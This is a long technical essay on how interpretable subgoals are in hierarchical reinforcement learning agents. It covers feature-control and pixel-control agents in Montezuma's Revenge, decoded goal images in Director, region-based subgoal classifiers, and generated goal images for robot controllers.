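The overlay shows how active the map is at each place in one frame, whereas the reward depends on the change in the map's mean as a share of the changes in all the maps. A small example shows how far apart these can be. Take a map of only 3 × 3 activations with a single bright spot on the left, which moves to the right in the next frame:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

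The cloud jumps across the picture, but the mean is 0.1 in both frames, so the sub-controller earns nothing. Now suppose that the spot appears in an empty map instead:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean rises by 0.1. If the changes in the other maps also add up to 0.1, the selected map's share is one half and the reward is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

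| Change in the selected map | Effect on the overlay | Mean before and after | Reward if the other maps change by 0.1 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spot of 0.9 moves from left to right | The cloud jumps across the picture | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| One spot of 0.9 appears | A new cloud appears | 0 and 0.1 | 0.025 |
| All nine activations rise from 0.5 to 0.6 | An even haze becomes slightly denser | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.025 |

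The other maps also matter, though the picture doesn't show them. If their changes had added up to 0.9 rather than 0.1, the new spot's value would have been 0.005, a fifth as much, but the overlay would have looked the same.

In a real game, a spot's mean activation seldom stays exactly the same as it moves. Unless the explorer moves by a multiple of the eight-pixel spacing, his position within the patches changes, which slightly changes the activations. When the other maps change little, even these small differences can produce a noticeable reward, though they are probably invisible in the overlay.

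Dilokthanakul and colleagues' explanation of the key sequence is harder to accept if the bright patch stays the same size and a constant distance ahead of the explorer. Walking towards the key then changes the picture but hardly changes the mean, so the sub-controller earns little reward. Their explanation works better for a trail that goes dark as the explorer passes over it, because every step then lowers the mean and earns reward.

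The sub-controller gets as much intrinsic reward for a rise in activation as for a fall, so if the trail activates again when the explorer turns back, walking back earns as much as walking forward did. A sub-controller that maximized only intrinsic reward could move the explorer back and forth along the trail for all 100 steps of the subgoal. The incentive to reach the key would have to come from something else, most obviously the game points that the key brings.

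The sword map poses a different problem. A map that changes only when the explorer takes the sword earns nothing until that moment, so its intrinsic reward is just as hard to find by luck as the sword itself. It can't guide the sub-controller across the room as a trail might. When the reward does arrive, it is small. At $\beta = 0.75$, the best setting in the score comparisons, the most that the selected map can add to the sub-controller's reward in one step is

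$$(1 - 0.75) \times 0.05 = 0.0125$$

Any game points for the sword can add at most 0.75 in the same step, which is 60 times as much. The map might still have been useful if it changed slightly during the approach, but that would contradict the description of it as active only at the sword.

### What else could the sword map respond to?

Several things on the screen change when the explorer takes the sword. The sword disappears, and the explorer is now standing or jumping in its place. Parker Brothers' manual, *Montezumas Revenge* (1984), describes an inventory window near the top of the screen that shows each tool until the explorer has finished using it, and a score box beside it. So a sword appears in the inventory, and if the sword brings points, the score changes too.

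The convolutional layers process single frames, so the map must be responding to something visible around that moment. Each possible trigger would produce a different pattern of activation at other times.

| What the map might respond to | What it would do at other times |
|---|---|
| The explorer touching the sword | Go dark as soon as he has taken it |
| The explorer's pose, such as the middle of a jump | Light up when he takes the same pose elsewhere |
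| The place where the sword was, now empty | Stay lit after he walks away |
| The sword in the inventory | Stay lit in other rooms until he uses the sword |
| A digit in the score | Light up whenever the same digit appears |

A filter that responds to a bare patch of background will also respond to other bare patches that look the same. For the map to light up only where the sword used to be, something around that place would have to be distinctive, such as the edge of a platform. The filter is also unlikely to be responding to the explorer's ordinary walking outline, which would have activated the map during his approach. It could still be responding to an unusual pose, which would be easy to miss because the explorer may well have to jump for the sword.

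The timing of the activity would further narrow down the possible causes. The statement that the map is active only when the agent completes the sub-task could mean that it flashes once or that it stays on. A single flash would suggest a response to the explorer's contact with the sword or to his pose, while continued activity would suggest a response to the empty place, the inventory or the score. The position of the cloud would also help, since a response to the inventory or score would appear at the top of the screen, far from any sword on the floor of the room.

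It is not quite certain that the network received the top of the screen. Dilokthanakul and colleagues describe reshaping the full 210 × 160 pixel frame, which would keep the inventory and score in view. But their code derives from OpenAI's, which cuts off the top 34 rows before shrinking the image. If they had kept that step, the network would have lost some or all of the inventory and score display, making both readings much less likely. The paper's description is the better evidence, so both readings remain possible.

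Ordinary play would eventually separate several of these candidates without any change to the network. According to AtariProtos, the explorer loses the sword after killing one spider, snake or skull with it. If the map responds to the inventory, it should go dark at that moment, wherever he is. The explorer can also carry only five items, according to Pixelated Arcade's *Montezuma's Revenge*, so with a full inventory he could reach the sword without picking it up. If the map still lit up, it would be responding to his contact with the sword or to his pose rather than to his taking it.

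The readings also imply different subgoals. If the map responds to contact with the sword, the sub-controller is rewarded for bringing the explorer to it. If the map responds to the inventory, the sub-controller is rewarded both for acquiring a sword and for using it up, so killing a skull would satisfy the subgoal as well as collecting the sword did.

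## Did the agent follow the subgoals it was given?

A selected feature map is a subgoal in the everyday sense only if selecting it changes what the explorer does. Dilokthanakul and colleagues first argued that part of the improvement in their agent's scores came from the meta-controller, which made the agent explore in longer stretches by directing the sub-controller to one subgoal after another. They withdrew most of this claim in an update to the paper on 22 November 2017.

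### The update of November 2017

Dilokthanakul and colleagues trained a flat A3C agent, with no meta-controller, on the same mixture of game points and feature-control reward that the sub-controller receives. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the notes to their code, they conclude that the meta-controller's decisions apparently "do not significantly contribute" to the hierarchical agent's success.

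The earlier runs at $\beta = 1$, without intrinsic reward, complete the comparison.

| | Game points only | Game points and feature-control reward |
|---|---|---|
| No meta-controller | Plain A3C | About as good as the full agent |
| With a meta-controller | About as good as plain A3C | The full agent, better than plain A3C |

Adding the feature-control reward raised the score, but adding a meta-controller made little difference. In the revised abstract, Dilokthanakul and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage more to learning useful features from intrinsic reward than to exploring with reusable skills. In the 2019 journal version, they also attribute most of the benefit to the representations learned during training. In the thesis, Dilokthanakul credits the extra training signals.

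The update covers one game and gives neither scores nor the number of runs. It also leaves out how the flat agent's reward worked. The formula needs a chosen map, and a flat agent has no part that chooses one. Adding up the reward over all 32 maps wouldn't help, because the total is always 0.05. The program may have used one map throughout or drawn maps at random. Either way, the agent reached a similar score without learning which map to choose.

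### Useful features and useful choices

The features can help an agent even if it gains nothing from choosing between them. Like Jaderberg and colleagues' auxiliary tasks, the feature-control reward gives the network a training signal at almost every step. If the network's filters learn to distinguish the explorer from the ladders and ropes, this helps the sub-controller reach the key, whichever feature map it is being rewarded for.

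The choice of feature is useful only if the sub-controller behaves differently under map 17 than under map 4 and the meta-controller picks the better map for the situation. The update gives reason to doubt the second condition but not the first.

The sword map may therefore detect some part of the sword scene well without having influenced the explorer, and the overlay would look the same whether or not it had.

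The subgoals may have changed the agent's behavior even though the scores were equal. The explorer could take a different route to the same key under each signal, or waste more time jumping about under some of them, and still finish with the same score. In one published sequence, the pixel-control agent moves to its selected patch, but in another it takes the key instead.

### How much reward is a subgoal worth?

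The sub-controller's rewards give some idea of how closely it should follow a subgoal. At $\beta = 0.75$, the best mixture, a map with an average share of the change earns

$$100 \times (1 - 0.75) \times 0.05 \times \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.04$$

over the 100 steps of a subgoal. Taking the key earns 0.75, about 19 times as much. To match the key, the chosen map would have to account for 60 per cent of the change in all 32 maps, averaged over the full 100 steps. The balance is very different at lower values of $\beta$.

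| $\beta$ | Average map, 100 steps | One key | Share of change needed to match the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 60% |

At $\beta = 0.25$, a map with only about twice the average share is worth as much as the key, so the sub-controller has a strong incentive to follow its subgoal. Yet the agent scored best at 0.75, the setting that gave subgoals the smallest nonzero weight.

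Discounting makes the subgoal somewhat more competitive when the key is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a key 70 steps away is worth $0.75 \times 0.99^{70} \approx 0.37$, while 100 steps of intrinsic reward are worth at most 0.79, so a 47 per cent share would equal the key's value. An even smaller share could delay the explorer. If he spends the full 100 steps changing the map before setting off for the key, the delay reduces the key's discounted value by about 0.24. A share of about 33 per cent would make up for that loss, assuming he would otherwise have earned the average share. Dilokthanakul and colleagues don't report what shares their maps reached.

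Where the sub-controller's expected game reward is zero, even a very small intrinsic reward can determine what the explorer does. Subgoals are therefore most likely to guide him in the long stretches between milestones. At the key, and at the sword if it also brings points, the game already rewards him for taking the object, whichever map is selected. Milestones produce clear pictures, but the explorer's behavior there is weak evidence that a subgoal influenced him.

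### Changing the subgoal and watching the behaviour

A direct test would change the subgoal signal and leave everything else alone. A researcher could save the game shortly before the explorer takes the sword, together with the memory of both recurrent networks, and restart from that point many times. The signal can then be altered in several ways:

- **Fix it.** Hold one signal for 100 steps, and repeat this for all 32. If the explorer takes the sword in 90 of 100 restarts under signal 17 but in only 20 under the others, the signal matters. If he takes it in about 90 under every signal, it doesn't.
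- **Shuffle it.** Let the agent play whole games, but pass on the meta-controller's usual choices in random order. Each signal is as common as before but no longer matches the situation. Any drop in the score measures what the choices were worth.
- **Swap it.** Replace the signal partway through a subgoal and see whether the explorer changes course.

The researcher could also record each map's share of the change under each signal, in a table with 32 rows for the signals and 32 columns for the maps. If the sub-controller follows its subgoals, each map's share should be largest under its own signal, so the largest number in each column should fall on the diagonal. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing what any map encodes. Dilokthanakul and colleagues published no test of this kind.

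Retraining an agent without its subgoals tests whether it needs them to learn, which is a different question from whether it follows them. *LangForce* (2026) describes an example with a vision-language-action policy, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction has much the same role as a subgoal signal. A policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images were usually enough to determine the task.

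*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a swap test on OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy. The researchers kept the same starting arrangement of objects but gave the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene. On one set of tasks, the policy carried out the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent of episodes and the instructed task in at most 1 per cent. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference either. Someone who watched the policy only with its normal instructions would have thought it was following them.

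This doesn't happen on every task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that blanking the instructions barely changed the same policy's success at handling single objects but significantly reduced its success on long tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions led a policy to switch to other tasks it had seen demonstrated, though not always to the one requested. An instruction seems to matter least when the scene already predicts the task. The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* is such a scene, since its layout never changes and its first reward is always the key.

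A researcher can also replace poor subgoals with good ones to find out which part of an agent is causing failures. In a simulated pushing task, *Mind the Gap* (2026) replaced the upper part's subgoals with real future states from recorded data. The lower part then succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials, so it could follow suitable subgoals, and the main weakness was in how the upper part generated them.

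### Options that become alike

If the explorer behaved the same way under all 32 signals, the feature-control agent would have a problem well known from Option-Critic. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists several forms of this problem, in which options can shrink to single actions, one option can take over the whole task, or several can become very similar. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that an agent whose options last for one action, or whose single option never ends, is effectively flat.

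Each of the feature-control agent's options lasts 100 steps, so the options can't shrink, but they can become alike. The intrinsic reward favours different behaviour under each signal, but game points favour the same behaviour whatever the signal. The meta-controller, which learns only from game points, can make this worse. If the sub-controller fetches the key under every signal, the meta-controller gets the same points whichever signal it chooses. Its training then favours no signal over the others, and its choices may be close to arbitrary.

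Some designs train the upper level to choose subgoals that the lower level can reach. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) tests some subgoals during training and penalises the upper level when the lower level misses them. Without these tests, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in time. The feature-control agent has no such penalty, so its meta-controller loses nothing by choosing a map that the sub-controller ignores.

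Vezhnevets and colleagues also warned that training the upper part through the lower part's errors would turn its goals into meaningless internal variables, so they trained it separately to predict advantageous directions. But the lower part of a Feudal Network also receives game points, unlike in the original 1993 feudal design. It can earn those points without following its subgoal, so the subgoals need the same tests.

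Even options that do behave differently may not be separate skills. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studied Option-Critic in a small grid of four rooms, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent needed an average of 962.5 steps to reach the goal with one option and 117.4 with eight. The improvement was almost the same, from 963.2 steps to 122.5, when the agent had to choose a new option at every step, so it is weak evidence that the agent had learned long-lasting skills.

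Liu and Jing found that a typical option had become stuck on a wrong action in about 59 per cent of the grid's positions, whether the agent had one option or eight. In one version of the grid, the chance that every option was wrong in the same position fell from 59 per cent to 4 per cent as options were added. The extra options were mainly backups for one another, so naming the eight after places in the rooms would have implied a division of labour that didn't exist. When Liu and Jing restored random exploration during training, a single option was enough to solve the task.

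### When does hierarchy help?

The result of the 2017 update is not unusual. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through mazes or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent that took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. With rewards summed over a few steps, the shadow agent nearly matched the hierarchical one, so the flat agents' main problem had been finding good experience rather than learning from it.

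Nachum and colleagues also trained five flat agents on the task reward and put one of them, picked at random, in control for several steps at a time. This matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, although no upper part was making decisions. They concluded that hierarchy helped mainly through better exploration, but cautioned that other designs and tasks might give different results. Dilokthanakul and colleagues emphasised better features instead. Both explanations may be right, since Nachum and colleagues used map coordinates as goals, which left the agent no goal features to learn. Success did not depend on a learned choice of subgoals in either case.

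Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchy also helps agents that learn only from recorded data. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) compared two such agents on a maze task. The hierarchical agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the flat one 16 per cent. Zhou and Kao attribute the gap partly to the recordings, which contain many more good examples of reaching nearby goals than distant ones. They then trained a flat agent using subgoals, and it matched or beat the hierarchical methods across 20 datasets, so subgoals can evidently help even when they are used only in training.

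Other recent agents keep their hierarchy when they act, and it helps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 78 per cent success on a pushing task for a hierarchical planner, against 35 per cent for a slightly larger flat one. In a small test on a real robot, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that the best hierarchical system placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, a simpler hierarchy 9 and a flat policy 3.

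The most relevant counterexample is *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), which made the same comparison as the 2017 update, giving a flat agent the same additional rewards as the hierarchical agent, but got the opposite result. In one task, the agent fights a horde of zombies and has to retreat to heal. The hierarchical agent has one option rewarded for points and another rewarded for health. The flat agent, trained on a weighted sum of these rewards, stopped improving after about five kills, while the hierarchical agent continued to improve. The hierarchical agent also outscored flat agents on the dungeon game *NetHack* after 30 billion steps of training. A hierarchy without separate rewards for its options did no better than a flat agent.

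The likely reason is that the two rewards conflict. Fighting reduces health, so a flat agent rewarded for both has an incentive to avoid fights. The hierarchical agent can pursue points at one moment and health at the next, with its upper part deciding when to switch. Henaff and colleagues also found that their options behaved differently from one another and that the upper part chose between them according to the situation. Their health option gets no reward for killing zombies, whereas the feature-control agent's sub-controller gets the same game points under all 32 signals.

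## Are subgoals given in pixels easier to read?

The pixel-control agent's subgoal is a patch of the screen, so an observer can draw it on a screenshot as a white square and see where the agent is supposed to cause change. Dilokthanakul and colleagues published two such sequences from *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one, the explorer goes to the chosen patch and jumps about in it, which keeps its pixels changing and earns intrinsic reward. In the other, the meta-controller chooses a patch over a ladder that the explorer has to climb to get the key. The explorer goes there, but when the meta-controller moves the patch elsewhere, the sub-controller takes the key instead of going to the new patch.

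The jumping is better evidence that a subgoal guided the explorer than anything in the key and sword overlays, because jumping on the spot earns no game points. But it is only one sequence, and an agent that jumps a lot will sometimes jump inside the chosen patch by chance. The start of the ladder sequence is weaker evidence because the ladder is on the way to the key, so the explorer might have gone there whichever patch was selected.

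The rewards can explain how the ladder sequence ends. At $\beta = 0.75$, the sub-controller gets at most 0.0125 per step for changing the chosen patch. If the key is ten steps out of the way, the sub-controller gives up at most 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25 in intrinsic reward by fetching it and coming back, and gets 0.75 for the key. Dilokthanakul and colleagues use the sequence to argue for giving the sub-controller game points, which keep it from being "completely at the mercy of the meta-controller".

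With patches, an observer can also see that the sub-controller did not follow its subgoal in this sequence, because the white square marks one place and the explorer is in another. If the feature-control agent had failed to follow a feature map in the same way, nobody could have seen it from the screenshots.

### What should happen in the patch?

A patch of 14 × 14 pixels covers an area 35 pixels high and about 27 wide in the game's own frame, enough for the explorer and an object beside him. The intrinsic reward depends only on the patch's share of the change in pixels, whatever causes that change. Jumping within the patch therefore earns a lot, because it changes pixels at nearly every step, while taking an object earns little, because the object disappears only once. A patch over the key is a poor way to get the agent to take the key, since the explorer would earn more intrinsic reward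 by jumping next to it for 100 steps.

The explorer may even do best by standing still. Suppose a skull is rolling through the chosen patch and nothing else on the screen is moving. The patch then accounts for all the change, and the sub-controller earns the maximum reward. If the explorer walks around elsewhere, the patch's share falls. An observer who saw him waiting on the far side of the room would probably conclude that he was ignoring the subgoal, even though he was following it perfectly.

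The patch also doesn't show why the meta-controller chose it. The meta-controller may have selected the ladder because climbing it leads to the key, or more or less at random. A patch always covers the same pixels, but these can contain a ladder in one room and solid wall in the next, so what the explorer can do there varies.

### Objects chosen by hand

Kulkarni and colleagues specified the event as well as the place. Their internal critic tests for a relation between two objects, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* that relation is always the explorer reaching the object chosen as the goal. They suggest the same scheme would work in other games. In *Asteroids*, for example, the agent could earn reward for getting a bullet to reach an asteroid, or for keeping its ship from reaching one. A person can write down such a subgoal before training, and the program can check it at every step.

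Because each subgoal has a clear moment of success, Kulkarni and colleagues could plot a success rate for each one. The agent first learned to reach the right-hand door and the middle ladder, and later the key and the bottom ladders. By the end of training, the meta-controller was choosing the key and the two bottom ladders increasingly often. Making the same plot for the sword agent would require first deciding what counts as success.

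Even a subgoal that names an object can be misread. The explorer can touch a door without a key, so "reach the door" doesn't necessarily mean "open the door". The agent learned to reach the right-hand door before it was good at fetching the key, so in many of those early successes it probably didn't open the door.

The main drawback of these subgoals is that they require prior knowledge. Kulkarni and colleagues needed their custom detector because finding objects in images without labels was still an open problem, and they listed automatic object discovery as one of the things their agent would need to play the whole game. They also trained the sub-controller on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps before training both parts of the agent together.

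### Goals decoded into images

An agent can also learn its own goals, which a network then converts into images. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with an agent called Director in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Director has a world model, a network that compresses what the agent has observed into a state of 1,024 numbers and predicts how actions will change that state. The world model's decoder learns to rebuild the camera or screen image from the state. Director's goals are also lists of 1,024 numbers, so the decoder can turn them into images too.

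Director chooses and pursues a goal as follows.

1. Every eight steps, the meta-controller picks a code with eight positions, each of which has eight possible values. This gives $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible codes.
2. A separate network expands the code into a goal of 1,024 numbers. It has learned to do this by compressing states from the agent's experience into codes and rebuilding them.
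3. The sub-controller chooses actions and earns reward for making the agent's state similar to the goal.

The pictures are for the researchers, and neither controller uses them. They are much easier to describe in words than an activation overlay. In one maze, where a four-legged robot sees through a camera on its body, the goals showed a purple wall, then the object that brings reward, then a brown wall behind it. In the survival game *Crafter*, they showed an inventory with more wood and later a pickaxe and a sword, which the agent went on to make. For a simulated walker, they showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground.

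In a Google Research article of the same title, Hafner (2022) explains that Director's sub-controller gets no reward from the task and learns only from similarity to its goals. So if the robot walks to the purple wall, the sub-controller can't be steering it there for game points, a possibility that makes the sword sequence hard to interpret.

The reward itself compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. For a goal $g$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$, it is

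$$r_t = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max\left(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\right)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the double bars mean a list's geometric length. For example, with two numbers instead of 1,024, the goal (3, 4) has length 5. A state of (3, 4) earns 25/25 = 1, and (4, 3) earns 24/25 = 0.96. A state of (1.5, 2) points in the same direction as the goal but is half as long, so it earns 12.5/25 = 0.5.

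Two goals could therefore produce similar pictures and still reward different behaviour. For example, a goal can include speed, which a still image can't show, so Hafner and colleagues think the walker's goals probably also call for moving forward fast. From the picture alone, a body leaning forward with its feet off the ground could equally well be falling over.

The decoder may also leave out small objects. It learns by reducing the squared error over all the pixels, and a 4 × 4-pixel object in a 64 × 64 image covers only 0.4 per cent of them. Leaving the object out adds little to the error, even if it matters a great deal to the task.

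The decoder can also draw things that were never there. Suppose a state is equally consistent with a frame that contains a key, where a certain pixel is 1, and a frame without the key, where that pixel is 0. If the decoder outputs 1 or 0, its average squared error is 0.5, but if it outputs 0.5, the error is always 0.25. Training therefore favours a pale key that no real frame contains. The decoder will also produce an image for any list of 1,024 numbers, including one that represents a goal the agent could never reach, so a plausible image doesn't prove that the goal is possible.

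Another difficulty is that each goal covers the whole state. A *Crafter* goal shows both an inventory and a landscape, and the reader has to guess which one matters. Hafner and colleagues judged that the meta-controller focused less on specifying the landscape, but the sub-controller's reward doesn't weight the two separately. For future work, they suggest using masks to restrict a goal to the relevant parts of the state.

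Readers also need to know the task. In a maze game where collecting an object teleports the agent to a random place, Director's goals showed the teleport animation. Taken literally, the goal is to see the animation. Hafner interprets it as the meta-controller communicating the task, which is to collect the object. That interpretation is convincing only to someone who knows that the animation plays after the agent collects the object.

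Checking whether Director has reached a goal is harder than it looks. The meta-controller replaces the goal after eight steps but often learns to choose the most distant goals that the sub-controller can reach, so the agent may still be far from its goal when the goal changes. In those cases, the picture of the goal is better read as a direction of travel than as a prediction of the next few frames.

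These readable goals didn't reduce performance on tasks with sparse rewards. Over five training runs per task, Director learned to reach the goal in all four robot mazes, while Dreamer, a similar agent without a hierarchy, succeeded only in the smallest. Director took about 20 per cent more computing time than Dreamer. On more ordinary tasks, it fully matched Dreamer only when the sub-controller also received task reward, which brings back the competing objective that makes behaviour hard to interpret.

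Researchers still use decoded goals in this way. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) decodes learned subgoals into images of a maze, where floor colours and wall layouts indicate where the agent should pass. In another maze, it decodes them into coordinates, which were evenly spaced when the destination was far away and began to overlap as the agent got close. This pattern would be hard to measure from images.

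### Subgoals that depend on part of the screen

Bagaria and colleagues built an agent that learns which parts of the screen a subgoal should depend on, without the handmade list of objects that Kulkarni and colleagues needed. In their September 2026 paper, they compare this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who has just balanced for the first time will try to repeat the speed and balance, but not the weather or the colour of their T-shirt. Bagaria and colleagues call the usual alternative, in which a subgoal covers everything in view, "state-reaching".

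The agent creates a subgoal when it comes across something new. A network estimates the novelty of each screen as roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen similar screens. A screen seen once scores 1, and one seen 100 times scores 0.1.

1. The agent uses an existing option to reach a known subgoal and explores from there.
2. It looks for a spike in novelty, meaning a screen whose score is more than one standard deviation above the running average. It also collects one or more familiar screens from around the same time for comparison.
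3. A computer-vision program divides the novel screen into candidate regions. In the two simpler test domains, it traces outlines against a static background. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it uses the Segment Anything Model, a network trained in advance to separate the objects in an image.
4. An attribution method estimates how much each region contributed to the spike, and the agent keeps the regions that contributed most.
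5. The agent stores the novel screen and the selected regions as a classifier. A later screen that matches the stored one in those regions satisfies the subgoal.

In the simpler domains, the attribution step replaces one region at a time with its counterpart from the familiar screen. Suppose a screen has a novelty of 0.9. If putting the key back where it was lowers this to 0.4, the drop of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the agent keeps the key. If resetting a door lowers the novelty only to 0.88, the agent discards the door.

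This can fail when regions overlap in their effects. Imagine two unfamiliar objects, either of which would be enough to raise the novelty by 0.6. Replacing one changes nothing, because the other is still there, so the agent would discard both. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Bagaria and colleagues therefore use a method that approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A region's Shapley value, written here as $\phi_i$, is its average contribution to the rise in novelty:

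$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(E_o \text{ with } i) - v(E_o)\Big)$$

The $k$ regions can be added to the screen in $k!$ orders, and $o$ ranges over these orders. $E_o$ is the group of regions added before region $i$ in order $o$, and $v$ is the rise in novelty that a group of regions produces. In the example, each object adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a value of 0.3 and neither is overlooked. Attribution methods have weaknesses, but these values explain what the novelty network responded to and determine which regions the classifier will check.

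The matching rule in *Montezuma's Revenge* compares boxes around the selected regions. Two boxes match if their overlap is more than 30 per cent of the total area they cover. A box ten pixels wide can therefore shift sideways by five pixels and still match, since it shares 5 of 15 columns with the original, but not by six, since it then shares only 4 of 16. This makes a box around the explorer easier to interpret, because he has to be in roughly the right place and a small change of pose won't matter unless it changes the box considerably.

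In this game, the option times out after 100 steps if the screen never matches. The subgoal signal is also readable, because the sub-controller receives the selected parts of the stored screen with everything else set to zero. The signal and the rewarded event so come from the same few regions, whereas in the sword agent an observer sees only a number between 1 and 32.

Some of the subgoals are close to what a person might have written. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one classifier checks whether the explorer has entered a particular room, and another checks whether he is holding the sword near two skulls, just before he can score by killing one. In *MiniGrid-KeyCorridor*, a grid of rooms with a key and a locked door, one subgoal is met when the agent enters the locked room containing the ball, wherever the key is. Another requires the agent to be in the middle room on the left while the key is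 in the hallway, which is an exact condition but has no obvious purpose.

Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on *MiniGrid-KeyCorridor*, *VisualTaxi* (a grid on which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger) and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with five random seeds each. They compared it with two agents without a hierarchy, one of which sought out novelty, and with a hierarchical baseline called Pixel Equality. This baseline discovers subgoals the same way, but counts one as reached only when the squared differences over the whole image total less than 0.01, so even a skull in a slightly different position could prevent a match.

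The agent with cropped-region classifiers had the best final score in all three domains. Pixel Equality beat the novelty-seeking agent on *MiniGrid-KeyCorridor* but did worse on the other two. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the median classifier matched 71.4 states, with a reported spread of 11, so a typical subgoal applied to many different screens. The number of options levelled off at around 200.

Bagaria and colleagues also gave both agents the same fixed set of novel screens from *Montezuma's Revenge* and switched off further discovery. This tested whether Pixel Equality had lost only because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals explores less and finds worse ones. Over four seeds, Pixel Equality still scored 0, while the agent with cropped regions reached about 1,100 points. The choice of regions therefore makes a large difference in itself, though both scores are far below those of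 the best agents without readable subgoals.

The method has limits that affect its readability. An outside program proposes its regions, and Bagaria and colleagues note that such programs favour whole objects, so the method could miss a subgoal that depends on something less object-like. Some classifiers check things the agent can't control, such as the position of a moving enemy. Bright objects such as a white skull could also draw too much of the attribution, an effect the researchers reduced by rescaling the images before estimating novelty. A novelty spike explains why the agent created a subgoal, but not whether the subgoal is useful for the task.

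### When the subgoal is a generated image

In some recent robot systems, the subgoal is itself a picture. An image or video generator draws the scene as it should look a little later, and a lower-level controller moves the robot to match it. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a general-purpose robot model that can use such images, explains that an instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, whereas a picture can show it. Nothing is lost in decoding either, because the person and the controller see the same image, though they may respond to different things in it.

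*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) documents several ways generated subgoal images mislead the controller. A robot that was supposed to put a red pepper in a bowl received an image that didn't lead towards the bowl, hesitated and dropped the pepper. When the task was to put a piece of sushi in a bowl, some images showed the gripper reaching for a drawer handle instead, and one contained a blue, bowl-like object that didn't exist. In a simulated environment absent from its training data, the generator often drew blocks with the wrong shapes and colours.

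They tried two remedies. First, they added a filter that scores several candidate images and passes on the one most likely to advance the task. Second, they varied the colours and cropping of the current image and the goal image separately when training the controller and the filter, so that both networks learned to cope with mismatches between the two images. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must carry out up to five instructions in a row, the remedies together raised the average number completed from 2.94 to 3.69. On four tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose from 54 to 70 per cent.

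The separate results on CALVIN are more relevant to reading subgoals. The filter alone raised the average only from 2.94 to 2.96, while the training change alone raised it to 3.51. Choosing images that made sense for the task helped very little while visual flaws could still disrupt the controller. A person looking at those images would probably have ignored the flaws and named the right subgoal, but would still have predicted the robot's behaviour badly.

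The filter also sometimes chose the wrong image. In one case, the robot was told to put a banana in a drawer but received an image of the banana going into a bowl. It followed that image until later ones directed it back to the drawer. The image was useful here because an observer could see that the subgoal was wrong before the robot had finished acting on it.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, measured which properties of an image matter for control. They kept two trained robot controllers fixed on CALVIN and changed only the image generator, testing nine generators. They then correlated the generators' rankings on various image qualities with their rankings on task success, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Choosing the right object and showing it in the right final state each had a correlation of about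 0.9 with success. Photorealism had a correlation of 0.25 for one controller and 0.07 for the other.

This is encouraging for reading subgoals from images, since "which object, and where it ends up" is something a person can put into words. It also means that a realistic image is not necessarily an effective subgoal. Under one controller, images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a leading commercial generator, led to success on 4.4 per cent of five-step tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent for a smaller generator that Chatterjee and colleagues had trained to mark where objects start and finish. On a second benchmark, designed to resemble real robot tests more closely, Gemini's images did best, but with a success rate of only 12.5 per cent. All of these tests were in simulation, and one of the controllers was GHIL-Glue's own, which might have been more sensitive to realism without its special training.

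A correct picture doesn't guarantee success either. Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026), in *PILOT*, used a video generator to produce subgoal images for a real robot arm. They found by inspection that every video showed the task being completed, but the robot succeeded in only 68.8 per cent of 80 trials. The system moves on to the next image after a fixed number of steps, so if a grasp takes too long, the robot starts pursuing a later stage before it is holding the object.

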